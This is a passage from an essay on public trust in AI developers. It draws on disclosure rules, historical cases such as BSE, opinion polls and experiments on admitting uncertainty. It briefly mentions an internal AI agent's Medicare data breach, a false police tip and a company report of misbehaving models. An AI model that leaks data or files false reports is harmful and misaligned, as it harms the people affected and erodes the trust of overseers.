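Critics reply that the public still relies on claims it cannot check, made by companies that profit from them. OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for potentially record-breaking share sales in autumn 2026, and Axios describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are not too dangerous. Brinsa argues that if models help to build their successors, any oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure.

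Outside evaluators partly answer this objection, because the public can rely on someone with less to gain than the company. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access still has a reason to soften its criticism. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February report and later received more access. This is reassuring, but it is only one evaluator's experience with one company.

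### What the law requires

Two laws now require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their makers a year later. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

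| What the developer must disclose | Rule | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety framework, and a report with each new model | SB 53 | The public, with redactions |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from models in use inside the company | SB 53 | California's emergency services office |
| Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | SB 53 | The same office |
| A summary of the training data | AI Act | The public |
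| Technical documentation | AI Act | The EU's AI Office, on request |
| Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity | AI Act and code, for the most powerful models | The AI Office |

Much of this information goes to officials rather than the public. That may be a sensible compromise, because a regulator can check a claim without publishing a trade secret. SB 53 allows companies to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can, and keep the originals for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

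The rules on incidents would probably not have helped Australia. Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident concerns death, injury or catastrophe, so neither the Medicare breach nor the false police tip seems to qualify. The AI Act deals with models that companies put on the European market, whereas the Medicare agent was internal. Even if a 15-day limit had applied, it would have run from the day OpenAI discovered the breach, so it would have shortened the 29 days but not the 54.

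### How closely this resembles the earlier cases

The two versions of Anthropic's August report are the closest parallel to the BSE case. Anthropic published its estimate without the sentence saying it might be too low, much as ministers repeated Southwood's "most unlikely" without the warning that went with it. METR pointed out the omission within three months, while the fullest official account of BSE took more than a decade. As with the Windscale fire report, the people who held the evidence also decided which version the public could read, but METR could at least tell readers that a fuller version existed.

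Unlike British ministers in earlier controversies, AI developers often warn the public about risks rather than offer reassurance. Ministers said that beef was safe, and in 1986 Kenneth Baker told Parliament that Chernobyl posed no risk to health. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. If people distrust these companies, reassurance can't be the only reason.

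The biologists who publicised the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1974 are a better comparison, but they stopped the experiments they were worried about, while AI developers have mostly kept building. Warnings can also benefit the people who give them. A company that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and some signatories of the August letter, including Microsoft, sell security products. This gives a sceptical listener a reason to discount the warnings, though it doesn't make them insincere or wrong, and the Medicare breach is some evidence that they were right. It also leads to a question that the focus groups on GM food would have recognised, about who decided that companies should make something they consider so dangerous.

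Developers do sometimes offer reassurance, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on 5 December when they said the cryptographic weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public." As with Baker's statement, the evidence is secret and the public has to take the claim on trust. Baker's statement left the Cumbrian farmers unprepared for what followed. Anthropic and OpenAI did better in one respect, because they told everyone to start replacing the affected systems. But they did not say which systems those were, so a hospital or small bank that wants to follow the advice has to rely on the National Security Agency's general guidance.

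## Surveys: does knowledge bring trust, and who trusts AI developers?

Surveys reach the many people who stay out of a controversy, whom case histories mostly miss. They can also directly test the deficit model, which holds that ignorance turns people against science. If that is right, people who know more should like science better.

### How much knowledge explains

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, gathered the raw data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Each survey included a short quiz, with true-or-false items such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and asked about attitudes, such as whether modern science does more harm than good. For each survey, the researchers calculated how closely quiz scores tracked attitudes after adjusting for age, sex and education, then averaged the results.

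The average was 0.08, where 0 means no link and 1 means that knowledge predicts attitudes perfectly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so knowledge accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in attitudes. This figure is approximate because 0.08 is a regression coefficient rather than a simple correlation. Someone who scored higher than 84% of people in their country on the quiz would, on average, be at about the 53rd percentile for enthusiasm about science.

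Poor measurement probably makes the link between knowledge and attitudes look weaker than it is, since a few quiz questions are a crude test of what people know. But even if the quiz and the attitude questions were each only 60% reliable, the true correlation would be about 0.13, so knowledge would account for less than 2% of the variation in attitudes.

The link between knowledge and attitudes depended on the subject. General scientific knowledge had a correlation of 0.14 with favourable attitudes to science as a whole, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, but it was practically unrelated to attitudes to GM food. Knowledge of genetics predicted attitudes to GM food better. Allum and colleagues conclude that knowledge close to the subject matters most, but adding up their own estimates gives a correlation of only about 0.07 between knowledge of genetics and attitudes to GM food.

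People with more general knowledge were slightly less favourable towards environmental science. One sample statement for that scale was that science would repair environmental damage without people having to live very differently. A well-informed person has good reason to disagree with that, so a "negative" answer can reflect greater knowledge.

The small positive link extends beyond rich countries. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found it in all but one of 144 countries, using a 2018 survey.

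A small average correlation could also hide large effects that cancel out. The 2008 paper cites British research from the early 1990s in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology held either very positive or very negative views of it. If learning made half the population more favorable and the other half more hostile by the same amount, the correlation would be zero even though everyone's attitude had changed. We would expect this pattern if disputes come from values, since each side would use new facts to strengthen its own case. The surveys therefore count against ignorance as the main source of opposition, but they don't show that knowledge has no effect.

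### The best evidence for the deficit model

Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, tested American adults on science and genetics, and asked them how well they thought they understood GM food and how strongly they opposed it. The stronger people's opposition, the lower they scored and the more highly they rated their own understanding. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany, and for gene therapy.

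If they are right, ignorance could be part of the problem and leaflets could still fail, because people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to read about it. But the pattern did not appear for climate change, so it does not hold for opponents of scientific consensus in general. The quiz also covered biology, so an opponent who failed it may still have had a sound view about who should pay when GM pollen spoils an organic crop.

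In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands and found that knowledge of GM technology predicted attitudes to GM food better than general scientific knowledge did. They then taught American students the science behind GM food over five weeks. The students came to like GM food more, were more willing to eat it and thought it less risky.

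This is better evidence than a correlation, because the teaching came before the change. But the students learned from a university, not a company selling seed, and the researchers measured attitudes to the food, not trust in Monsanto or the regulators. The discussion groups in Britain's GM debate, whose members chose their own reading, became more worried about the risks. Both results could be right, because a genetics course removes the mistaken fear that eating a foreign gene will alter your own, while people who read freely come across questions that the course leaves out.

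We also can't assume that lessons about AI would have the same effect. Most scientists who study GM food think it is as safe to eat as other food, so a student who learns more about it becomes less worried. But some of the people who know most about advanced AI warn about it, and a student who learned what they know might well become more worried.

### Does trust cause acceptance, or follow from it?

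Surveys regularly find that people who trust the regulators of a technology also tend to accept it. This fits Wynne's view that opposition comes from doubts about institutions, but accepting a technology could also lead people to trust its regulators.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, used three sets of data on British attitudes to GM food to compare two accounts of trust. In the first, people who trust the regulators conclude that the risks are small and the benefits real, and so accept the food. In the second, people start with a general feeling for or against GM food, which affects their answers about its risks, benefits and regulators. The second account fitted the data better. The general feeling explained much of the overlap between the answers, and the researchers concluded that trust was an "expression or indicator" of how acceptable people found GM food.

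A shopper might be repelled by the idea of a GM tomato without ever having considered whether the government regulates GM food well. If a pollster asks her, she says no, because she thinks a good regulator would have banned it. Her distrust is sincere, but it did not cause her opposition, so a campaign to improve the regulator's image would not persuade her to buy the tomato.

People in the study answered all the questions at about the same time, so the data can fit one account better than the other but cannot show which opinion someone formed first. The order may also vary, and trust seems more likely to come first when people have a history with an institution. The Cumbrian sheep farmers had dealt with the agriculture ministry for years and had lost money by following its advice, so they had reasons for distrust that did not depend on their feelings about caesium. Most British shoppers,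 by contrast, had never dealt with the committee that approved GM soya.

### Competent, but do they listen?

The largest recent survey of trust in scientists divides trust into parts. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, questioned 71,922 people. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. But the answers to the separate questions differed a good deal:

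| Belief about scientists | Share who agree |
| --- | --- |
| They are qualified to conduct high-impact research | 78% |
| Most of them are honest | 57% |
| They are concerned about people's wellbeing | 56% |
| They pay attention to other people's views | 42% |

People were much surer that scientists know their work than that scientists listen. This supports Wynne's claim that people usually complain about how experts treat others, not about whether experts are clever. The 58% who didn't say that scientists listen may include people who gave a neutral answer, so they don't necessarily all think scientists ignore others. Scientists were fairly well trusted despite their lower rating for listening, so listening may matter less to overall trust than Wynne's case histories suggest, or matter mainly once a dispute has begun.

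### How Americans rate AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a similar method to compare AI scientists with climate scientists and with scientists in general. They asked a representative panel of American adults about five qualities: credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to people. Respondents rated AI scientists worst overall.

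The difference came mainly from one part of the prudence score, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. About 25 years earlier, focus groups raised a similar concern about GM food when they asked who would be responsible for effects that nobody had foreseen. The belief is partly correct for AI, as the Medicare breach showed.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* considers whether people were wary of AI simply because it was new. It reports that opinions of AI scientists did not improve significantly from 2024 to 2025, although AI had become more common in daily life. One year is a short time to get used to something new, but later polls have not shown opinions improving either.

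A person's ideology and choice of news media predicted opinions of climate scientists much better than opinions of AI scientists. Lead author Dror Walter said that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". Opinions about AI may therefore be easier to change than opinions about the climate, because fewer people have tied them to a party.

### What Americans told Pew

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, has the fullest series of American polls on AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's survey of February 2026. SSRS, a firm that conducts interviews for Pew, gives results from June, and *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) gives one from November. The first row of the table comes from Pew's regular survey on science and is included for comparison.

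| Question | Date and sample | Answer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests | October 2025, 5,111 adults | 77% have a great deal or a fair amount | Pew Research Center |
| Confidence in tech company leaders to do the same | November 2026 | 33% have confidence | Ludwig |
| Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | February 2026, 5,119 adults | About 60% have little or none | Gottfried and colleagues |
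| Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | The same survey | 67% have little or none | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Speed at which AI is advancing | The same survey | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly | Gottfried and colleagues |
| AI's effect on society over the next 20 years | The same survey | 40% negative, 16% positive, 31% equally both | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | June 2026, 3,488 adults | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited | SSRS |

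Americans have much more confidence in scientists than in the heads of technology companies, who scored lower than any other group in the November survey. So distrust of AI developers is not part of a general rejection of experts. However, "tech company leaders" includes people who run social networks and online shops as well as AI developers, so some of the low score may reflect opinions of those businesses.

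Concern about AI has grown quickly since 2021, when 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited. Pew's latest survey, of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, found that opinion had worsened again during the year. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people thought AI was moving too fast. The shares expecting AI to have a negative effect on the environment and on schools over the next 20 years also rose sharply, and young adults accounted for much of that increase.

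The survey took place within weeks of the news about the Medicare breach and Anthropic's own report of misbehaving models. It would be tempting to blame the fall in opinion on such incidents, but the sharp increases were in worries about the environment and education, which secrecy about safety tests can hardly explain. (Companies do keep back some relevant facts, such as how much computing power they use for training.)

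According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, Democrats are now more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. This is probably because a Republican president took office in January 2025. People's confidence in a regulator can evidently change without their learning anything about AI.

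### Use without trust

In February 2026, 49% of American adults told Pew that they used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although the question had changed slightly. Worry about these products grew as well. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people do, but 48% of them expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup polls for Bentley University, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

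Some of this use is reluctant. King's College London reported on a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026, in which 42% deliberately limited how much AI they used and 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI altogether. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman distinguish cooperation from trust, and a person may use a chatbot without trusting it because her employer expects her to. She may also trust it to draft a letter but not to keep the letter private. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it, but 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure.

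YouGov drew the same contrast after asking 1,287 American adults on 4 December 2025 how far they trusted AI systems to go beyond providing information and make decisions. It concluded that greater exposure had not led to greater trust, especially where personal data, money or health were involved. It advised that businesses and policymakers must "clearly communicate why AI should be trusted". This advice fits Wynne's second version of the deficit model, in which the public lacks trust and better explanation will supply it. It also assumes that AI should be trusted, which YouGov did not investigate in the poll.

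The wariness extends to the industry's leaders, according to Euronews (2026), which cited a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine of them. The respondents were aged 18 to 34 (TechSpot, *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*, 2026). A low score in such a poll is hard to interpret because some respondents may never have heard of the person they were rating.

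### Experts like AI but doubt the companies

In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, recruited from authors and speakers at AI conferences, the same questions. The experts were much more hopeful. The Next Web (2026) reports that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected a positive effect on medical care, and 61% and 24% expected one on schools. 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 19% of experts expected more jobs and 33% expected little change.

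The experts may be more hopeful because they know more, as the deficit model suggests. But people who are enthusiastic about AI are also more likely to make a career of it, and those who do stand to gain from its success. The public was not hostile to every use of AI either. Like the experts, it expected more good from AI in medicine than in schools.

The experts' answers about companies are harder to reconcile with the deficit model. In the same survey, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, although the experts mostly expected AI to do good. Knowledge seems to go with optimism about AI without bringing much trust in its developers.

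Among the experts, about 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with about 39% of those at private firms. Company researchers may have seen careful work that outsiders can't see, in which case more openness would raise trust. Or they may be loyal to their employers, in which case the academics are the better judges. But machine learning professors have no more access than the general public to a company's private risk reports, so they are also outsiders when judging its conduct.

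### Britain and the countries with more trust

British opinion is similar to American opinion. On 13 January 2025 YouGov asked 5,697 adults how favourable or unfavourable they felt about "technology companies that create artificial intelligence (AI) models", and only 18% felt favourable (*How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies*, 2025). Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that by autumn 2026 about three in five Britons had a negative opinion of AI companies. Still, tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

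Concern about AI itself has grown more slowly in Britain than in the United States. In June 2026, 52% of respondents to the King's College survey saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 48% in October 2023.

Elsewhere, many people are enthusiastic about AI. In the 2025 international polling that Stanford HAI compiled, Indonesia and China had some of the highest rates of agreement with hopeful statements about AI, and Japan had some of the lowest. In a separate chart, India and Nigeria rank highest on both trust in AI and choosing to use it at work, while the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany rank low. In the previous year's edition of the AI Index, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

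Some of the gap probably comes from polling methods. Online surveys in countries such as India and Indonesia reach people who are richer, more urban and better educated than average, and people in some countries are more likely to agree with any statement a pollster offers. But the gap is too large for these effects to explain all of it. India and Nigeria also ranked near the top of the 68-country survey of trust in scientists, which suggests that opinions of AI partly follow a wider confidence in science. People in fast-growing economies may also expect to gain more from new technology, as diabetics did from recombinant insulin.

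### What the polls leave open

The same few American companies supply AI to much of the world, and they withhold the same technical knowledge from users in Nigeria and Germany. If closed expertise alone determined how much people trusted AI, Nigerians and Germans should report similar levels of trust. China is an exception because most people there use Chinese models. Closed expertise could still affect trust in combination with something else, such as a recent scandal or a strong press, but a survey taken at one time cannot separate these causes.

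Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. In a poll by Quinnipiac University (2025), Americans said by 73% to 13% that businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. The question covered any business that uses AI, including banks and shops, not only developers. As with the shopper and the GM tomato, someone who dislikes AI for other reasons will probably agree that companies are hiding something. A better test would be to poll the same people just before and just after a company's secret came out. Even then, they would be reacting to the secret itself as well as to the secrecy.

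Small differences between polls mean little. *What does the public think about AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, warns that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. Poll questions also measure different opinions, such as whether people like a company, are confident that it will develop AI responsibly or expect it to protect their data.

Even a careful survey misses most of the people it tries to reach. Park (2026), in *Methodology*, reports a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points for Pew's October survey, and 88% of the panel members Pew approached took part. But the response rate falls to 3% when it counts everyone who had refused to join the panel or had left it. Pew adjusts its results to match the population on characteristics such as age, but it cannot fully correct for differences in temperament. If people who distrust institutions also tend to ignore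 letters from research organisations, the true level of distrust is higher than the polls suggest.

Polls also can't show that the distrust is mistaken. Pew measured trust, but whether AI developers are trustworthy depends on what they do. Most of these polls didn't ask people the reasons for their answers or test what they knew about the companies' conduct, so they count well-founded and groundless doubts the same way. A woman who told Pew in February 2026 that she had little confidence in AI companies might have been thinking of a science-fiction film. If she learned in September how late OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach, she would have had a better reason for the same answer.

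## Experiments on admitting uncertainty and bad news

The officials who played down mad cow disease feared that frankness would cause alarm. Others have feared that admitting doubt would make them look incompetent. Survey experiments can test both fears by giving readers the same news with or without an admission and asking how much they trust the information and its source. Readers have mostly reacted more calmly than officials expected, but the news in these experiments has usually come from scientists or governments, not from companies describing their own products.

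### A range or a vague sentence

The most thorough tests are the five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

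On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 among people who read only the estimate, 4.31 among those who saw the range and 3.51 among those who read the vague sentence. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. Average trust in the report's writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

Psychologists often express such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. At a *d* of −0.55, a typical person who read the admission trusts the number less than about 71% of those who did not read it. Pooling their first four experiments gave the researchers these effects:

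| What the text added to the estimate | Trust in the number (*d*) | Trust in the source (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying it could be higher or lower | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The sentence may do more damage because it contains less information. The range shows that the unemployment estimate is probably within 5% of the truth, while the sentence could mean an error of a thousand people or half a million. As van der Bles and her colleagues point out, readers who had never thought of the number as uncertain are right to trust it a little less afterwards. Trust in the source is therefore the better test of whether admitting uncertainty backfires, and a range hardly affected it.

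Adding only "estimated" or "around" did no harm, but only because readers thought the number no more uncertain than they would have without the word. When the researchers halved or doubled the width of a range, people's sense of the uncertainty barely changed. Many apparently noticed the range without working out what its width meant. Ranges also confuse some people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes focus groups on breast screening in which less educated women were confused by a confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the data) and trusted the information less.

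The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some visitors read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The 1,531 respondents had chosen to take part, and about three-quarters were men.

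Other studies have found much the same. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested how 10,519 people responded to ranges around COVID-19 statistics. Trust in the number may have fallen slightly, but trust in the source did not. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of those studies showed no effect.

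This result undermines the officials' fear, but also the hope that admitting uncertainty earns trust. The evidence is weak, since only 7 of the 28 studies had no major design flaws. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), the "certain" comparison texts in 18 studies already contained words such as "about" or "maybe", which would make an effect harder to detect. All but one of the 28 studies used invented texts, and almost all measured trust immediately after reading.

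### Who loses trust, and over what kind of doubt

People can react in opposite ways even when the average effect is zero. The review that described the breast-screening groups also cites studies in which 25–49% of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how different people would react to being told about uncertainty. They first asked 600 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Each then read that the vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. Some also read why the evidence was uncertain. A second experiment asked 1,001 people about extreme weather.

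People trusted the message and its source less when admitted uncertainty weakened evidence they agreed with, and more when it weakened evidence they disagreed with. Someone who fears vaccines, for example, is more likely to trust a scientist who says "we found no link, but our data are limited" than one who says only "we found no link". A supporter of vaccines reacts the other way. This pattern held on both sides of each argument, and the researchers found no sign that admitting uncertainty pushed them further apart.

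In the British experiments, by contrast, attitudes to immigration made no difference to how people reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. Dries and her colleagues suggest that those texts were not controversial enough. Readers may also vary in how much doubt they accept. After an American experiment with journalism about brain imaging, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) concluded in *Too sure or not sure enough?* that trust may depend on whether scientists' uncertainty matches what knowledgeable readers tolerate.

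The effect of admitting uncertainty also depends on the reason for it. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined results from 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), while reporting that experts disagreed lowered it (*d* = −0.12). *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found a similar pattern in earlier experiments, none of which showed a positive effect from reporting disagreement among experts.

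Admitting uncertainty is honest only if the uncertainty is real. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replaced a text describing the scientific consensus that vaccines and autism are not linked with one that stressed uncertainty (University of Copenhagen, 2026). A Vienna-led team of psychologists showed versions of the text to 2,989 American adults. Those who read the new version thought side effects were more likely, were less sure that vaccines were safe and were less willing to be vaccinated, according to LISAvienna. The lead researcher, Robert Böhm, wants officials who mention uncertainty to explain how it fits into the whole body of research.

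### Bad news about vaccines and nuclear power

A drawback is harder to admit than a margin of error because it gives people a reason to refuse. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* on more than 13,000 people, about half American and half Danish. Some read vague messages about a vaccine, and others read messages that openly described either its good or its bad features.

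In this experiment, openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argues that officials can discuss hesitancy with people when it is based on real drawbacks, and that openness secures trust for the next crisis. The first claim is reasonable, but a survey experiment cannot confirm the second, which is a forecast covering years.

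*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared a persuasive message with a balanced one. In April 2021, the researchers recruited 2,928 unvaccinated British adults. One group read a text adapted from the National Health Service website, which called COVID-19 vaccines "safe and effective". Another read a longer version with trial results, side-effect rates, the range of effectiveness and a statement that nobody knew how long immunity lasted. The two groups were about equally trusting and equally willing to be vaccinated.

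The second experiment gave 1,034 people either the government's arguments for a new nuclear power station or a balanced account. Readers of the balanced account rated both the information (4.92 against 4.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.17) and its producers (*d* = 0.20) as slightly more trustworthy. But those who read the government's arguments supported the power station more. Because the experiment had no group that read nothing, it can't show whether the one-sided text raised support, the balanced text lowered it, or both.

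In both experiments, the balanced text gained most trust among people who started out doubtful. Among the 14% who were most enthusiastic about vaccines, the persuasive text did slightly better. The experiments also provide little evidence about understanding, because Kerr's team asked people how well they had understood the text instead of testing them.

The philosophical paper *Lying increases trust in science* interprets the evidence to mean that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it. If so, the surest way to gain trust would be to report only good news, even if that meant lying. The paper treats this as a problem and proposes solving it by teaching people that science is fallible. Petersen's results contradict the general claim about bad news. One possible explanation is that disclosing a vaccine's side effects makes an authority look honest and reflects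 badly only on the vaccine, whereas admitting fraud or a careless error also reflects badly on the scientists themselves.

### When experts reverse their advice

The strongest experimental argument for admitting uncertainty early is that it limits the loss of trust if the advice turns out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 people read a statement by a fictitious health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to heart muscle inflammation. Some versions admitted no uncertainty, while others admitted it without explanation or attributed it to the small number of people vaccinated so far or the difficulty of tracking patients. Everyone then learned that the statement had been wrong. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that trust fell less among people who had read about the uncertainty beforehand,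 and that explaining its cause did not seem to harm trust.

Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a similar test in two stages with 2,165 people in December 2020, when hardly anyone had been vaccinated. Giving a range for the safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical vaccine did not make people less willing to take it. When participants were then told that the results were worse than expected but within the range, those who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine. In a third experiment, by Batteux and colleagues, a government representative overstated how well a vaccine worked. According to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, trust in the representative generally fell, but less if the first message had conveyed uncertainty.

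These experiments resemble the Cumbrian case, in which scientists forecast that restrictions on sheep would last three weeks. A forecast of "three weeks, or years if peat behaves differently from clay" would have prepared farmers for what happened. But the range in the Stedtnitz experiment protected trust because it included the eventual result, so a narrow range chosen to sound precise might not have helped the farmers. The farmers also lost money by following the advice, whereas the participants lost nothing and learned of the error minutes after the original claim.

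### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is fragile because it takes a long time to build and a single mishap or mistake can destroy it. He called this the asymmetry principle. To test it, he asked people to imagine 45 news events at a nuclear power station and to say whether each one, taken on its own, would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and by how much (*Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*; Slovic, 1998).

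In a study Slovic published in 1993, 103 college students often gave bad events, such as a cover-up of a possible safety problem, the highest possible rating for impact on trust, but rarely did so for good events, such as a year with no reported problems. The only good event with a substantial effect was the creation of a local advisory board with legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic suggested that bad events are more visible than good ones, that people give them more weight and find their sources more believable, and that distrust sustains itself because people avoid the contact that might correct it.

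However, a discovered cover-up is stronger evidence about a manager than a quiet year. Suppose nine in ten managers are honest and never hide a fault, and the dishonest ones are caught hiding a fault in one year out of five. A year without a discovered cover-up should raise a resident's confidence that her manager is honest from 90% to only about 92%, because most dishonest managers also get through the year without being caught. A discovered cover-up should cut it to zero. She could therefore react like Slovic's students without being biased towards bad news.

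Later research found that how much bad news outweighs good depends on what people already think. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's existing trust in the industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. In 2004, Poortinga and Pidgeon tested how 396 British people responded to news about GM food. Bad news had more effect than good news overall. But people with firm views, for or against, mostly gave weight to the news that suited them, and only those in the middle clearly reacted more to bad news than to good. So a scandal probably does the most damage among people who haven't made up their minds.

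All these participants were predicting how they would react to imagined events. Someone who says a cover-up would destroy her trust may forget a real one within a month.

### Philosophers' objections to openness

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John disputes the assumption behind much of this research that scientists ought to be open. He uses climate science as his example and starts from how laypeople learn from experts. They believe that scientific institutions endorse only claims that meet scientific standards, and that any claim that meets those standards is good enough for them to accept.

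Openness can destroy the first belief if people have a false picture of science. Suppose a man thinks that real scientists never use judgement or argue about which data to leave out. If he watches competent scientists at work, he will conclude that they are breaking the rules, and will stop believing conclusions that are true. Something like this happened in 2009, when hackers published emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Many readers took the scientists' informal talk as proof of fraud, though official inquiries found none. John concludes that scientists have no basic duty to be open, transparent, sincere or even honest. (He is denying that these are basic duties, not recommending routine lying.)

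The experiments support him on one point, since people find science less credible when they see experts disagree. But the experiments don't support a general policy of hiding uncertainty, because giving ranges and explaining gaps in knowledge did little or no harm.

Moore (2018) replied that experts' distrust of the public is as important as the public's distrust of experts. In a 1961 survey he cites, about 90% of American doctors said they would rather not tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, though they had no evidence for this. Like the BSE officials, the doctors thought they were protecting people who could not cope with the truth. In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall also rejects John's conclusion that sustaining trust can justify lying or concealment.

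Concealment also fails once someone discovers what was hidden. The East Anglia emails became public through a hack, and nobody had explained beforehand how scientists normally talk to each other. It would be safer to correct false ideas about how scientists work in advance. The article that describes Batteux's experiment also cites a study in which readers found tentative results less credible, but not after a message explaining that tentative results are a normal part of science. That study did not vary how tentative the results were, so it is only weak evidence that such explanations work.

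In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill raised a different objection, that transparency destroys secrecy but may do little to limit deception. People who know their words will be published may write more evasively, so an institution can publish a great deal and look honest without being honest.

Experiment participants who read that unemployment was between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000 could not check either number, and would presumably have trusted an invented range just as much. If a balanced style makes skeptical readers more trusting, a dishonest company can use that style too. O'Neill recommends giving people information they can follow and check for themselves.

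In *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, Williams-Jones (2026) treats transparency as something institutions owe the public, whether or not it makes people trust them. On that view, the many experiments that found no effect are encouraging, because an institution risks little by being transparent.

### Companies that admit faults

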